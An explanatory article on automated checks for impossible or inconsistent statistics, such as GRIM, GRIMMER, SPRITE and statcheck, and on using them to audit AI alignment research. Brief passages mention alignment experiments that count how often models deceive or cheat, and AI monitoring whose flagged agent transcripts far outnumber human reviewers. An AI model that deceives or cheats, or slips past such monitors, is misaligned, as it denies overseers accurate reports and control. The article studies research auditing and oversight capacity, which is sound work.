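# Automated detection of implausible statistics and its use in auditing AI alignment research

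## What counts as an implausible statistic, and why alignment researchers want them found

An implausible statistic is a number in a research report that is impossible, that contradicts another number in the same report, or that real data collected as described would hardly ever produce. Researchers, many of them in psychology, have developed simple tests for such numbers, and most of the tests need only the published paper. Language models (AI systems trained on text that can read papers and write code) can now do much of the reading and arithmetic, which raises the question of whether they could check AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

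*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) includes a spoof study in which 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they believe that pigs can fly. Their average answer is given as 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the 28 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 after rounding, and 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

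### How to read a line of results

The spoof prints its findings in the usual style of a psychology journal. The Kool-Aid drinkers have M = 5.19, SD = 1.34, and a second group of 27 students, who drank plain water, have M = 3.87, SD = 1.41. The comparison between the two groups gives t(53) = 3.56, p < .001.

M is the mean, or average, which is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. For example, the five answers 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 add up to 20, so their mean is 4. Their distances from the mean are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of those distances add up to 16. Dividing 16 by one less than the number of answers gives 4, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 2. Means, standard deviations and percentages are all summary statistics, numbers that condense a data set.

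The t-value is the difference between the two groups' means, divided by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance from one sample to the next. The 53 in brackets is the number of students minus two. The p-value, calculated from t, is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the drink had no effect. Here it is less than one in a thousand. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the finding is false. Many fields treat a p-value below .05 as "statistically significant", so a small error near that threshold can change what a paper appears to have found.

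Anyone can recompute t from the means, the standard deviations and the group sizes. For the spoof it comes out at 3.56, exactly as printed. So this line of results passes one check and fails another: the t-value follows correctly from two means that no students could have produced. (The 3.87 is impossible as well, since 104 divided by 27 rounds to 3.85 and 105 divided by 27 rounds to 3.89.)

### Impossible, inconsistent and improbable numbers

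A number is impossible if no data of the kind described could produce it, so even a correct number can be impossible if the description is wrong. For example, 28 whole-number answers cannot have a mean of 5.19. But if one student left the question blank and the other 27 answers add up to 140, the mean is 5.19. The mean would then be right, and the mistake would be in the reported number of answers.

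Two numbers are inconsistent if either could be right but not both. Brown and Heathers describe two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77, for which the t-value is 2.31. If the author mistypes the higher mean as 5.63, the printed means and standard deviations imply a t-value of 3.36, but the paper still prints 2.31. A reader who sees only this mismatch can tell that something is wrong, but not which number is wrong. The same problem occurs in machine learning when a paper reports an accuracy that contradicts the error rates beside it. Strictly speaking, an impossible mean is also an inconsistency, between the mean and the stated number of people, but no data could produce that mean if the study is described correctly.

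Improbable numbers are arithmetically possible but very unlikely. Suppose that ten separately recruited groups of 28 people all have standard deviations between 1.33 and 1.35. With groups this small, and answers spread in roughly the usual bell shape, a group's standard deviation typically differs from the true value by nearly 0.2, so ten such close matches would take extraordinary luck. This reasoning is weak where it relies on assumptions about how real data behave. If those assumptions are wrong for the study at hand (perhaps the groups were not really separate), the matches may not have required such luck.

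### An inconsistency is not proof of fraud

Brown and Heathers attribute impossible means to transcription errors, other misreporting or deliberate manipulation. The printed number can look the same in every case. To investigate the causes of real examples, they requested the data behind 21 psychology papers in which they had found the more serious-looking problems. They obtained data, or enough detail to check the numbers, for nine papers, all of which contained genuine reporting errors.

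The causes Brown and Heathers could trace were mostly mundane. Several authors had given the wrong sample size, often because they had dropped some participants from the analysis but not from the count, or because some people had skipped questions. One author's spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells, so it treated one group's mean and standard deviation as two more participants in the other group. In another paper, the statistics program rounded 1.2849 to 1.285, and the authors then rounded that to 1.29 by hand. Others had copied the wrong figures into a table. Some of these errors changed nothing important, but Brown and Heathers thought there was a strong case for retracting one paper.

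These nine cases are weak evidence about the other twelve papers. Authors with an innocent explanation and tidy files have more reason to send their data than authors who invented it, so honest mistakes are probably overrepresented among the nine. Failure to send data is not an admission of fabrication either, because data get lost, and one author had left academia and could no longer be reached.

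An impossible mean is more suspicious when the reported t-value fits it perfectly. If an author mistypes a mean, the t-value should no longer match it, because the software computed t from the real data. When the two do match, someone may have invented the means and put them into an online calculator. Brown and Heathers call this potentially "a strong indication" that the test statistic is fictitious, but the inference looks weaker when it rests on a single result. In the pigs-can-fly example, changing one mean by 0.01 changes t by less than 0.03, so a small typing error plus ordinary rounding could leave an exact or very close match.

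*An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025), a free book about this kind of checking, says the purpose is to adjust how far a reader trusts a paper by testing its consistency, and that the analysis is "not designed to 'find fraud'". That is a sensible rule for an automated audit as well. If a program reports that a mean does not fit the sample size, others can verify it, whereas a report that the author cheated would be a guess about motive based on a numerical discrepancy.

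### Measuring how well a checker works

The flag can also be wrong. In one of the nine cases, Brown and Heathers found that they had mistaken an average over several questions for the answer to a single question, and the means that had looked impossible were fine. The mistake is evidently easy to make. A later commentary, *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), collects misapplications of the test from public debates about published papers.

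Three measures describe how often a checker is right. Suppose a program checks 1,000 reported results, of which 50 are wrong. It flags 60, and 40 of those are actually wrong.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Some authors call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real errors: 40 out of 60, or about 67%.
- Specificity is the share of correct results that the checker leaves alone. There are 950 correct results and it wrongly flags 20 of them, so specificity is 930 out of 950, or about 98%.

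Although this program has a specificity of 98%, a third of the authors it flags have done nothing wrong. Quoting only one of the three figures can make a mediocre checker look good.

### What alignment research looks like on the page

Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models. Researchers put a model into several hundred test situations and count how often it deceives, cheats or helps with something dangerous, or they build a monitor for such behaviour and measure how much it catches. The results are mostly counts and percentages, which suit arithmetic checks. One of Brown and Heathers's own exercises applies directly. If a report states that a model misbehaved in 29.1% of 847 tests, the two figures are inconsistent, because 246 cases would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

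Some alignment research appears in conference papers or in preprints, which authors post before peer review. AI companies publish a good deal of it themselves, in research posts and in the safety reports that accompany new models. Some also appears on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where review comes from readers who choose to comment. In all these venues, authors often release no data. They may consider it commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, or they may not have tidied it up yet.

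Outside readers of a safety assessment may see little of the evidence behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers. An outside reader can check whether the published numbers agree with one another, but has to take METR's word for much of the rest.

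### More research than people can check

The main reason to automate the checks is the volume of research. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, while the number of people able to check it grows much more slowly.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, according to Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press report *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that the share had been below 1% in February. According to the same article, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July.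 Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

A language model produced the 26% figure from private records, so nobody outside the company can recompute it. The figure also covers model development in general, so it does not measure how much *alignment* research AI does. It rose from under 1% in six months, a large enough jump that the increase seems real even if the exact figure is wrong.

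There is at least one clear example from alignment research proper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed. The bottom of the gap was the weak supervisor's performance on its own, and the top was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

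share recovered = (result − bottom) / (top − bottom)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, the agents designed every experiment, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A score like this is useful to a checker because anyone can recompute it, provided the report prints the result, the bottom and the top rather than only "97%".

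The same article warns that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck". This has arguably already happened in one area. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of them reach a human. The transcripts record agents at work, not research findings, but the ratio gives an idea of how limited human attention is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, raise the wider concern that oversight may not keep pace with automated research, and that automation may speed up AI capabilities more than safety work.

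Arithmetic tests may not be the right remedy. An AI agent that writes its tables directly from its own program should make fewer copying errors than a graduate student working from a spreadsheet. Its mistakes are more likely to be in the program, where they can produce numbers that are wrong but consistent with each other. An audit that checked only the paper would miss those mistakes.

### The steps of an automated audit

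The pigs-can-fly result shows how an audit works. The program first extracts the numbers and what they refer to, in this case a mean of 5.19 from 28 people who each answered one question with a whole number. It then chooses a test that fits. A mistake in either step makes the rest of the audit unreliable. For example, if the 5.19 were an average over three questions, there would be 84 answers, and the mean would be possible because a total of 436 would give 5.19.

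Next the program runs the calculation, which is the easy part. Then a person or a model has to judge whether a skipped question or a rounding habit could explain the flagged number, and whether the paper's conclusion would change if the number did. The last step, and the only one that can show what the mean should have been, is to compare the reported number with the data or the code, where the authors have released them. A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files and write and run programs, may be able to rerun the analysis.

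## Means and standard deviations that whole-number data cannot produce

The pigs-can-fly mean fails a test that Brown and Heathers named GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). The test requires only the reported mean, the sample size and the knowledge that every answer was a whole number.

When N people give whole-number answers, the sum of their answers, S, is also a whole number, and the true mean is S / N. The paper rounds that mean to two decimal places, so a printed 5.19 stands for a value between 5.185 and 5.195. Multiplying that range by 28, the number of Kool-Aid drinkers, puts the sum of their answers between 145.18 and 145.46. No whole number lies in that range, so the printed mean is impossible.

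By hand, it is quicker to start from the printed mean. In another of Brown and Heathers's examples, 52 people rate how far they believed a story about a dog that ate some homework, and their mean is 6.28:

1. Multiply it by the number of people: 6.28 × 52 = 326.56.
2. Round to the nearest whole number: 327.
3. Divide by the number of people and round as the paper does: 327 / 52 = 6.29.
4. Compare. 6.29 is not 6.28, so the mean fails.

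If 52 whole-number answers add up to 326, their mean is 6.27 to two decimal places. If they add up to 327, it is 6.29, so a reported mean of 6.28 is impossible. GRIM doesn't depend on the ends of the scale, so it works just as well on ages in whole years or counts of pizza slices.

### How wide the gaps are

The mean of whole-number data from N people must be a multiple of 1/N, which leaves gaps between the possible means. The size of these gaps is called the granularity, and for 28 people it is about 0.036. Only 28 of the 100 two-decimal endings, from .00 to .99, are possible with 28 people, so a mean with random decimals fails the test 72% of the time.

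Many studies ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers. If N people each answer L questions, or items, the mean covers N × L answers and its granularity shrinks to 1/(N × L). Brown and Heathers give the example of 21 people who rate how rich, famous and successful they feel, with an average "fabulousness" of 3.77. If the 63 answers total 237, the mean is 3.76, and if they total 238, it is 3.78, so 3.77 is impossible. If the paper reports the sum of the three ratings instead of their average, the granularity goes back to 1/N.

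The general formula appears in CRAN's *GRIM*, a guide to software that runs the test in the statistics language R. For a mean printed to D decimal places:

share of random means that fail = 1 − (N × L) / 10^D

The share is zero once N × L reaches 10^D, which is 100 for the usual two decimals. The possible means are then 0.01 apart, as close together as the printed ones. The range of possible totals is 1 wide, so it always contains a whole number and every mean passes. Five questions put to 25 people already exceed the limit, since N × L is 125. The limit is higher for percentages, because 29.1% is a fraction with three decimals. GRIM can therefore test such figures on samples of up to just under 1,000, as in the earlier example of 847 AI tests.

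The test also misses many errors below the limit. If 58 people have a mean of 4.28 and the author types 4.27, GRIM catches the mistake, but 4.26 is a possible mean and passes (van der Zee, Anaya and Brown, 2017, *Statistical heartburn*). GRIM is more likely to flag a paper with several mistyped means. With 75 people, a single mistyped mean has a 75% chance of passing, but the chance that six mistyped means all pass is only 17.8%.

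Invented numbers are also often ones that whole-number data cannot produce. The paper that introduced GRIM contains an example, in a spoof study that Brown and Heathers made up. They explain that the spoof's result became significant because someone added 0.40 to one mean and subtracted 0.40 from the other, and they give the original means as 4.79 and 4.27. But the 27 water drinkers could not have a mean of 4.27 either, since 115 / 27 rounds to 4.26 and 116 / 27 rounds to 4.30.

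### Standard deviations

Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, extended the idea to standard deviations. Anaya used a computer to list the variances (squared standard deviations) that small sets of whole numbers can have, and noticed that their decimal parts repeat. For sets of five, the list starts with 0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.4, and the decimal parts found between 0 and 1 recur between 2 and 3, between 4 and 5, and so on. GRIMMER compares a reported standard deviation with these patterns. Anaya had no proof that the patterns always hold.

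A short piece of algebra does the same job, as Allard, in *Analytic-GRIMMER*, later found. Square every answer and call the total of the squares Q. The usual formula for the standard deviation (SD) can be written as:

SD² = (Q − S²/N) / (N − 1)

and rearranging it gives:

Q = (N − 1) × SD² + S²/N

The paper reports N and the SD, and the GRIM check has already given S, the sum of the values. Q, the sum of their squares, must be a whole number because each value is a whole number.

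The sum of the answers, S, and the sum of their squares, Q, must also be either both odd or both even. Squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even, so replacing every answer with its square never changes whether the total is odd or even. This parity rule eliminates half of the values of Q that would otherwise be allowed.

Whole-number scores from ten people cannot have a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.22. The mean passes GRIM with a total S of 35, which makes S²/N = 35² / 10 = 122.5. The unrounded SD is between 1.215 and 1.225, so 9 × SD² is between 13.29 and 13.51. Adding 122.5 puts Q, the sum of the squared scores, between 135.79 and 136.01, and the only whole number in that range is 136. But Q must be odd when the total is odd, so the SD is impossible. The nearest possible values of Q, 135 and 137, would give SDs of 1.18 and 1.27.

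Allard tried the method on about 11 million combinations of mean, SD and sample size, with samples of 5 to 50 people. GRIM rejected 76% of them, and the new test rejected another 12%, half of those GRIM had passed. The new test also passed all 100,000 genuine samples that Allard simulated. Real mistakes are not spread evenly over all combinations, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how many errors the test would find in published papers.

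GRIMMER loses power as the SD grows. When the SD is reported to two decimals, rounding leaves a range for Q, the sum of the squared values, that is 0.02 × SD × (N − 1) wide. Whole numbers of the right parity are 2 apart, so no SD can fail the test once SD × (N − 1) reaches 100. For an SD of 2 that happens at 51 people, and the test also stopped working there in Anaya's simulations. For SDs below 1, it still rejected 56% of simulated combinations at 99 people.

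A failure can have dull causes. Anaya lists typing errors, rounding halfway through a calculation, data that include half points, and dividing by N where the reader assumes N − 1. (Dividing by N does not rescue the example of ten people, because Q would then have to lie between 137.26 and 137.51.)

### Rebuilding the data

GRIM and GRIMMER do not check whether the data could fit within the scale's minimum and maximum. Anaya notes that five positive whole numbers with a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 100.8 would pass, although the numbers must add up to 10, so none can be larger than 6. A checker can look for errors like this by trying to build a data set that fits everything the paper reports.

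*Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPRITE, a program that looks for sets of answers that match a printed mean and SD. It starts with a made-up set of answers that has the right size and total and stays within the scale. It then picks two answers, raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The mean stays the same, but the SD grows if the two answers move apart and shrinks if they move closer together. SPRITE repeats this step until the SD matches the printed one. It can produce hundreds of different solutions by starting again from other sets.

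The parity rule also applies here. Raising an answer a by 1 and lowering an answer b by 1 changes the sum of squares by 2 × (a − b + 1), which is always even. For the ten people with a total of 35, the sum of squares starts odd and stays odd however long the program runs, so it never reaches 136.

Reconstruction is most useful for numbers that are possible but describe something odd. Suppose that ten people rate their lunch from 1 to 7, with a mean of 4.00 and an SD of 3.16. Both numbers pass GRIM and GRIMMER, and neither looks strange. But they fit only one set of answers, in which five people chose 1 and five chose 7. A divisive question could produce that split, but it would be surprising in ratings of lunch.

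SPRITE takes a sample of the possible data sets and may miss some, so a failed search does not quite prove that none exists. Other programs, such as *CORVIDS* (Wood, 2018), search exhaustively. CORVIDS treats the number of people who gave each answer as an unknown. The sample size, the mean and the variance each supply an equation, and the program finds every whole-number solution, allowing for some rounding. Wood tried it on a study with a scale from 1 to 3, which gives three unknowns and three equations. For the first group, the only solution matched the raw data the researcher had shared. Wider scales usually have many solutions, and CORVIDS can take a very long time to list them.

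Nathanael Larigaldie's CLOSURE, available in the R package *unsum*, produces the same kind of complete list much faster. In the package's demonstration, 130 people answer on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9. CLOSURE finds 5,359 possible data sets. On average across these data sets, 67 people choose 1, 48 choose 5 and about 15 choose anything in between. Even in the least divided data sets, more than 80% of the answers are 1 or 5. A reader who knew the study could judge whether such a split made sense.

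Yes/no data need none of this machinery. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, every answer equals its own square, so Q equals S and the mean fixes the SD:

SD = √(mean × (1 − mean) × N / (N − 1))

When answers are coded as 0 for no and 1 for yes, the mean and sample size determine the SD. A test called DEBIT (short for descriptive binary test) compares this value with the printed SD. If 30% of 50 people say yes, the SD has to be 0.46. Unlike GRIM, DEBIT also works in large samples, because a mean of 0.30 requires an SD of 0.46 for 5,000 people too.

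### What GRIM found in 260 psychology articles

To try out GRIM, Brown and Heathers took 260 articles published between 2011 and 2015 in three leading psychology journals. They found the articles by searching for the word "Likert", the name for agree-or-disagree rating scales. Most had samples too large for GRIM or no whole-number data, which left 71 to test. In 35 of these, every mean they could check was possible. The other 36, or 51%, had at least one that appeared impossible, and 16 had several. In some of those 16, more than half of the testable numbers were wrong.

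The figure covers articles with small groups and rating scales, so it does not mean that half of all psychology papers contain impossible means. A single bad number among dozens was enough to put an article on the list. Brown and Heathers attributed 15 of the 36 to one or two probable typing errors and never asked those authors for data, so nobody knows how many of these flags were false alarms. GRIM also misses about half of random errors in groups of 50, so some of the 35 articles that passed probably had errors too.

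They asked the researchers behind the remaining 21 articles for their data. Nine sent it or supplied enough detail, five refused (two of them in identical words), two never replied and one was unreachable. The other four agreed to help but did not provide it. This was a poor response, since researchers publishing in two of the three journals had signed a promise to share data for this purpose.

All nine articles contained reporting errors, and GRIM had correctly detected an error in eight of them. Two articles needed extensive corrections. An earlier correction to one of the nine had left most of its problems in place. Another article reported a value of 1.5 for the difference between two whole-number ratings.

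The most common cause was a wrong or varying number of participants, which explained some or all of the impossible means in at least six of the nine articles. One article gave the wrong number, spelled out, as the first word of its method section. Another team had lost its final data to "a number of computer crashes" and sent an early version with notes on the differences. Once Brown and Heathers adjusted the sample sizes, the means came out right. So when a mean fails GRIM, the reported sample size is often the first thing to check.

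### The pizza papers

The best-known use of these tests began with a blog post by Brian Wansink, who ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. The post gave career advice to graduate students and mentioned several papers from one experiment at a pizza buffet, where diners paid either $4 or $8 and then answered questions about their meal. In a post titled *Statistical heartburn*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) notes that Wansink had called the experiment "flawed".

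Van der Zee and colleagues asked for the data. The only reply came from the lab's communications specialist, who suggested that they run the study again. They worked from the four published papers instead and listed about 150 inconsistencies, some of which a reader can spot without a calculator. For example, the mean of ten whole numbers always has a zero in its second decimal place, but one table gives means of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten diners.

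Others take more work to check. In the same table, 18 diners who ate two slices rate how guilty they feel, with a mean of 3.44 and an SD of 2.47. Their answers must total 62, and the only sum of squares that fits is 317. The parity rule excludes this combination because 62 is even and 317 is odd. The paper's next table gives the SD for the same result as 2.48, which is possible. The unrounded value would be 2.4787, so someone may have truncated it in the first table instead of rounding it.

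Careless rounding cannot explain the sample sizes. That paper lists 95 diners in its analysis, but the groups in one table add up to 89, and a statistical test in the text implies 87. Its diners also seem to be a subset of those in a second paper, yet it has 18 people who paid $4 and ate exactly two slices, while the second paper implies there were only 6.

The lab released its data in April 2017. Anaya and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical infarction*, found no evidence of fabrication but found a worrying number of missing and logically impossible answers, and recommended retracting all four papers. By then they had identified problems in at least 45 of the lab's publications. In a comment on Gelman's blog, Anaya also disputed the lab's account of the impossible means. The lab had made it seem that most of them came from skipped questions, which would make the real samples smaller than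 the printed ones, but many were larger.

One of the other publications was about veterans of the Second World War. *Pizzagate gets even more ridiculous* (Gelman, 2017) reproduces van der Zee's analysis of their ages. Almost all of them would have had to be 18 when the war ended to fit the reported mean, but that publication also describes them as having been through repeated heavy combat.

In September 2018 the medical journal JAMA retracted six of Wansink's studies, and Wansink announced his retirement within 48 hours. According to KAXE's *Cornell Food Researcher's Downfall Raises Larger Questions For Science* (2018), Cornell had told the journal that it could not vouch for the results because Wansink had not kept the original data. A faculty committee also found misreported data and problematic statistical techniques. The pizza papers had appeared in other journals. People began looking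 at the lab's work because of arithmetic checks, but JAMA retracted the six studies because of the missing data.

A commenter on Gelman's blog argued that the real offence in the pizza papers was p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting those that reach significance, and that the papers would be no more correct if every number added up. Gelman held a similar view. Anaya agreed that p-hacking was worse, but guessed that people who do it also tend to report their numbers carelessly, so GRIM could serve as a rough warning sign. This hypothesis is plausible, but a p-hacker who reports numbers carefully would pass every test described here.

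### How GRIM goes wrong

A GRIM failure shows that a mean is impossible only if the test's assumptions about the data are correct. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* discusses a dispute over the "Smell of Sex" studies, which tested whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each man's attractiveness score as a single rating, and several means looked impossible. The researchers who ran the studies replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, so the test should have used 2N or 3N ratings for N men. With that correction, some of the means became possible.

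Assuming the wrong number of questions can produce many false alarms at once. CRAN's guide lists six invented means from 40 people who each answered three questions. If a program assumes one question, three of the six means fail. With the correct setting, all six pass, but 120 answers are too many for GRIM to detect an impossible mean, so passing is not evidence that the means are correct.

Skipped questions and uneven groups cause similar problems. CRAN's guide discusses a study of 40 people in two groups, with means of 5.3 and 4.71. If each group had 20 people, 4.71 would be impossible. But the paper gave only the total, and splits of 17 and 23, 19 and 21, or 16 and 24 all make both means possible. Allowing any split makes the test much weaker, but assuming equal groups may lead a checker to report an error that the paper does not contain.

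GRIM also does not apply to data that were never whole numbers. Age is the usual source of mistakes, because some researchers record completed years and others calculate an exact age from the date of birth. Pain scores marked on a continuous line cause the same problem, as do times. The 2026 commentary advises critics to state the condition with the result, for example that a mean is impossible if the researchers recorded age in whole years.

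A missing final zero can change whether a reported mean is possible. For whole-number answers from 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the authors rounded to one decimal, since totals of 54 and 55 both give 3.4. If they rounded to two decimals and their software dropped the final zero, the mean was 3.40, and no whole-number total gives that.

Rounding matters most when a mean falls exactly halfway between two printed values, which with two decimals can happen only if the number of answers is a multiple of 8. The commentary describes a trial of relaxation exercises for cancer patients, in which groups of 40 had mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77. Totals of 227 and 231 give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which conventional rounding turns into 5.68 and 5.78, so the commentary counts both means as borderline failures. Brown and Heathers would have passed them, because they accept exact halves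 rounded either up or down. Their rule seems better for an audit that will check thousands of papers. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values, so the two means may well be wrong, but the GRIM result is not good evidence that they are.

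## Recomputing p-values from reported test statistics

GRIM and its relatives need whole-number data and usually small groups. A reader can check a p-value in a study of any size by recomputing it from the test statistic, such as t, and the degrees of freedom, which are printed in brackets after the statistic. In the pigs-can-fly spoof, t(53) = 3.56 gives a p-value of about .0008, which agrees with the printed p < .001.

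Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten automated this check in a free program called statcheck. LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) explains that the program looks for numbers that don't match, much as a word processor looks for misspelt words.

### How statcheck works

The program first converts a paper to plain text. This works well for web pages but less well for PDFs, because some publishers print signs such as "<" and "=" as small images, which the conversion loses.

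It then searches the text for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), which puts the test statistic, the degrees of freedom and the p-value in a fixed order, as in t(37) = −4.93, p < .001. According to the statcheck manual, the program can read t, F, chi-square, Z and Q tests, and correlations (r). It misses results that have anything extra in the sequence. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02, which the program overlooks because the MSE value comes before the p-value. It also misses most results in tables.

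The third step is to recompute the p-value, and the fourth is to compare it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. Pleunes (2025), in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, works through the example t(30) = 1.96, p = .059. The t-value before rounding could be anywhere between 1.955 and 1.965. With 30 degrees of freedom, 1.955 gives p = .05996 and 1.965 gives p = .05873. The reported .059 lies between them, so the result is consistent.

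If the paper had printed p = .069, statcheck would flag an inconsistency, but the result would be non-significant either way. A printed p of .049 would be more serious, because the paper would report a significant result that its t-value does not support. Nuijten and colleagues call this a gross inconsistency, and statcheck's output labels it a decision error.

The allowance for rounding favours the authors. For example, t(28) = 2.0 gives p = .055, but statcheck accepts a reported p < .05 because the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498. Another lenient case, from the manual, is t(99) = 1.95, p = .05. The recomputed value is .054, which rounds to .05, so the program does not flag it even if the authors call the result significant.

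One-tailed tests count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the prediction was right. By default, statcheck treats tests as two-tailed. An optional setting makes it search the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional", and if it finds one of them, it accepts any result that would be correct as a one-tailed test. For a reported result of t(18) = 2.09, p < .05, the two-tailed p-value is at least .0506 and the one-tailed value is about .025, so whether statcheck flags the result can depend on a single word elsewhere in the paper. Pleunes points out that this word may refer to a different analysis.

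### Errors in half of psychology papers

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. It could read 258,105 p-values, which came from 16,695 of the articles. Of those articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency.

The rates per p-value are much lower, at 9.7% for all inconsistencies and 1.4% for gross ones. An article with many tests has more chances to contain a mistake. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest error rates per p-value but the largest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%), because its typical article reports 19 tests, compared with 11 across the whole sample.

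Inconsistencies are similarly common in linguistics. Etemady and Roettger, in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, ran the program on articles from 13 journals and found at least one inconsistency in 49% of the articles that used significance tests.

In the psychology survey, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that researchers may round p-values down on purpose or may not double-check results they like. They also suggest that mistakes may go both ways equally often, but that journals prefer to publish the ones that produce a significant result.

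The size of a mismatch is a poor guide to how serious it is. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, Nuijten described results printed as p < .001 for which the program computes something like .80. The cause may be a typo, such as a t-value of 1.5 instead of 10.5. Nuijten is more suspicious of a printed p < .05 where the recomputed value is .06, since rounding down could have helped the paper get published.

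Anaya's guess about GRIM, that careless numbers might point to worse practices, could also apply to inconsistent p-values. In 2011, Wicherts and colleagues found more reporting errors in papers whose authors had not shared their data. A replication, *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, ran statcheck on 394 papers and checked every flag by hand. According to Pleunes, it found no robust evidence of this link, so an inconsistent p-value is not yet much of a reason to distrust the rest of a paper.

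Some errors are consistent with each other, so any check of this kind would miss them. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* gives the number of articles in the psychology survey as 39,717 instead of 30,717, and reports that statcheck could read results in 42% of them. The true share is 54%, but 42% is the correct percentage for the mistyped total.

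### How often the flags are right

The developers tested their program in *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) on 1,120 significant results from 48 articles, which other researchers had already checked by hand. The program found 685 of them, or 61.2%; Pleunes reprints the detailed counts. In an earlier comparison on almost the same articles, it failed to read 373 results, 201 of them because another number came before the p-value and 150 because they were in tables.

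On the 685 results statcheck found, its performance depends on whether the one-tailed setting is on and on what counts as an error. Eighteen of the flagged results were debatable. In seven, the authors printed p = .000, although a p-value can never be exactly zero. In the other 11, they corrected the p-value but printed the uncorrected degrees of freedom. The lenient rows below treat these 18 as false alarms, and the strict rows treat them as real errors.

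| Definition of an error | One-tailed setting | Errors flagged | False alarms | Errors missed | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Off | 34 | 26 | 0 | 100% | 96.0% | 57% |
| Lenient | On | 29 | 19 | 5 | 85.3% | 97.1% | 60% |
| Strict | Off | 52 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 98.7% | 87% |
| Strict | On | 47 | 1 | 5 | 90.4% | 99.8% | 98% |

The developers also report an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, but under the lenient definition only 34 of the 685 results were wrong, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Precision is more informative. With the default setting, between one in eight and nearly half of all flags were false alarms, depending on the definition.

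The developers' original table listed five false alarms in the last row instead of one, so the row's counts added up to 689 results instead of 685. Pleunes found the error while recalculating the percentages, and the developers corrected it.

### Corrected p-values

Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance, so researchers who run many tests often apply a correction. With three tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from .05 to .0167. Some researchers instead keep the threshold at .05 and multiply each p-value by three, so that .01 becomes .03. Both methods lead to the same decision, but .03 doesn't match the p-value recomputed from the reported t-value, so statcheck flags it.

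In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), the psychologist Thomas Schmidt called this an important flaw. The German Psychological Society (2016) cited his objection after statcheck reports appeared in bulk on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. The society worried about the damage a public flag does before anyone finds out that it is false.

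In their survey, the developers argued that corrections were too rare to matter, since only 96 of the 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". In their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), they added that no diagnostic tool is 100% accurate and that no known bug noticeably affected their estimates. A year later, in their validity study, they conceded that corrections were more common than they had thought.

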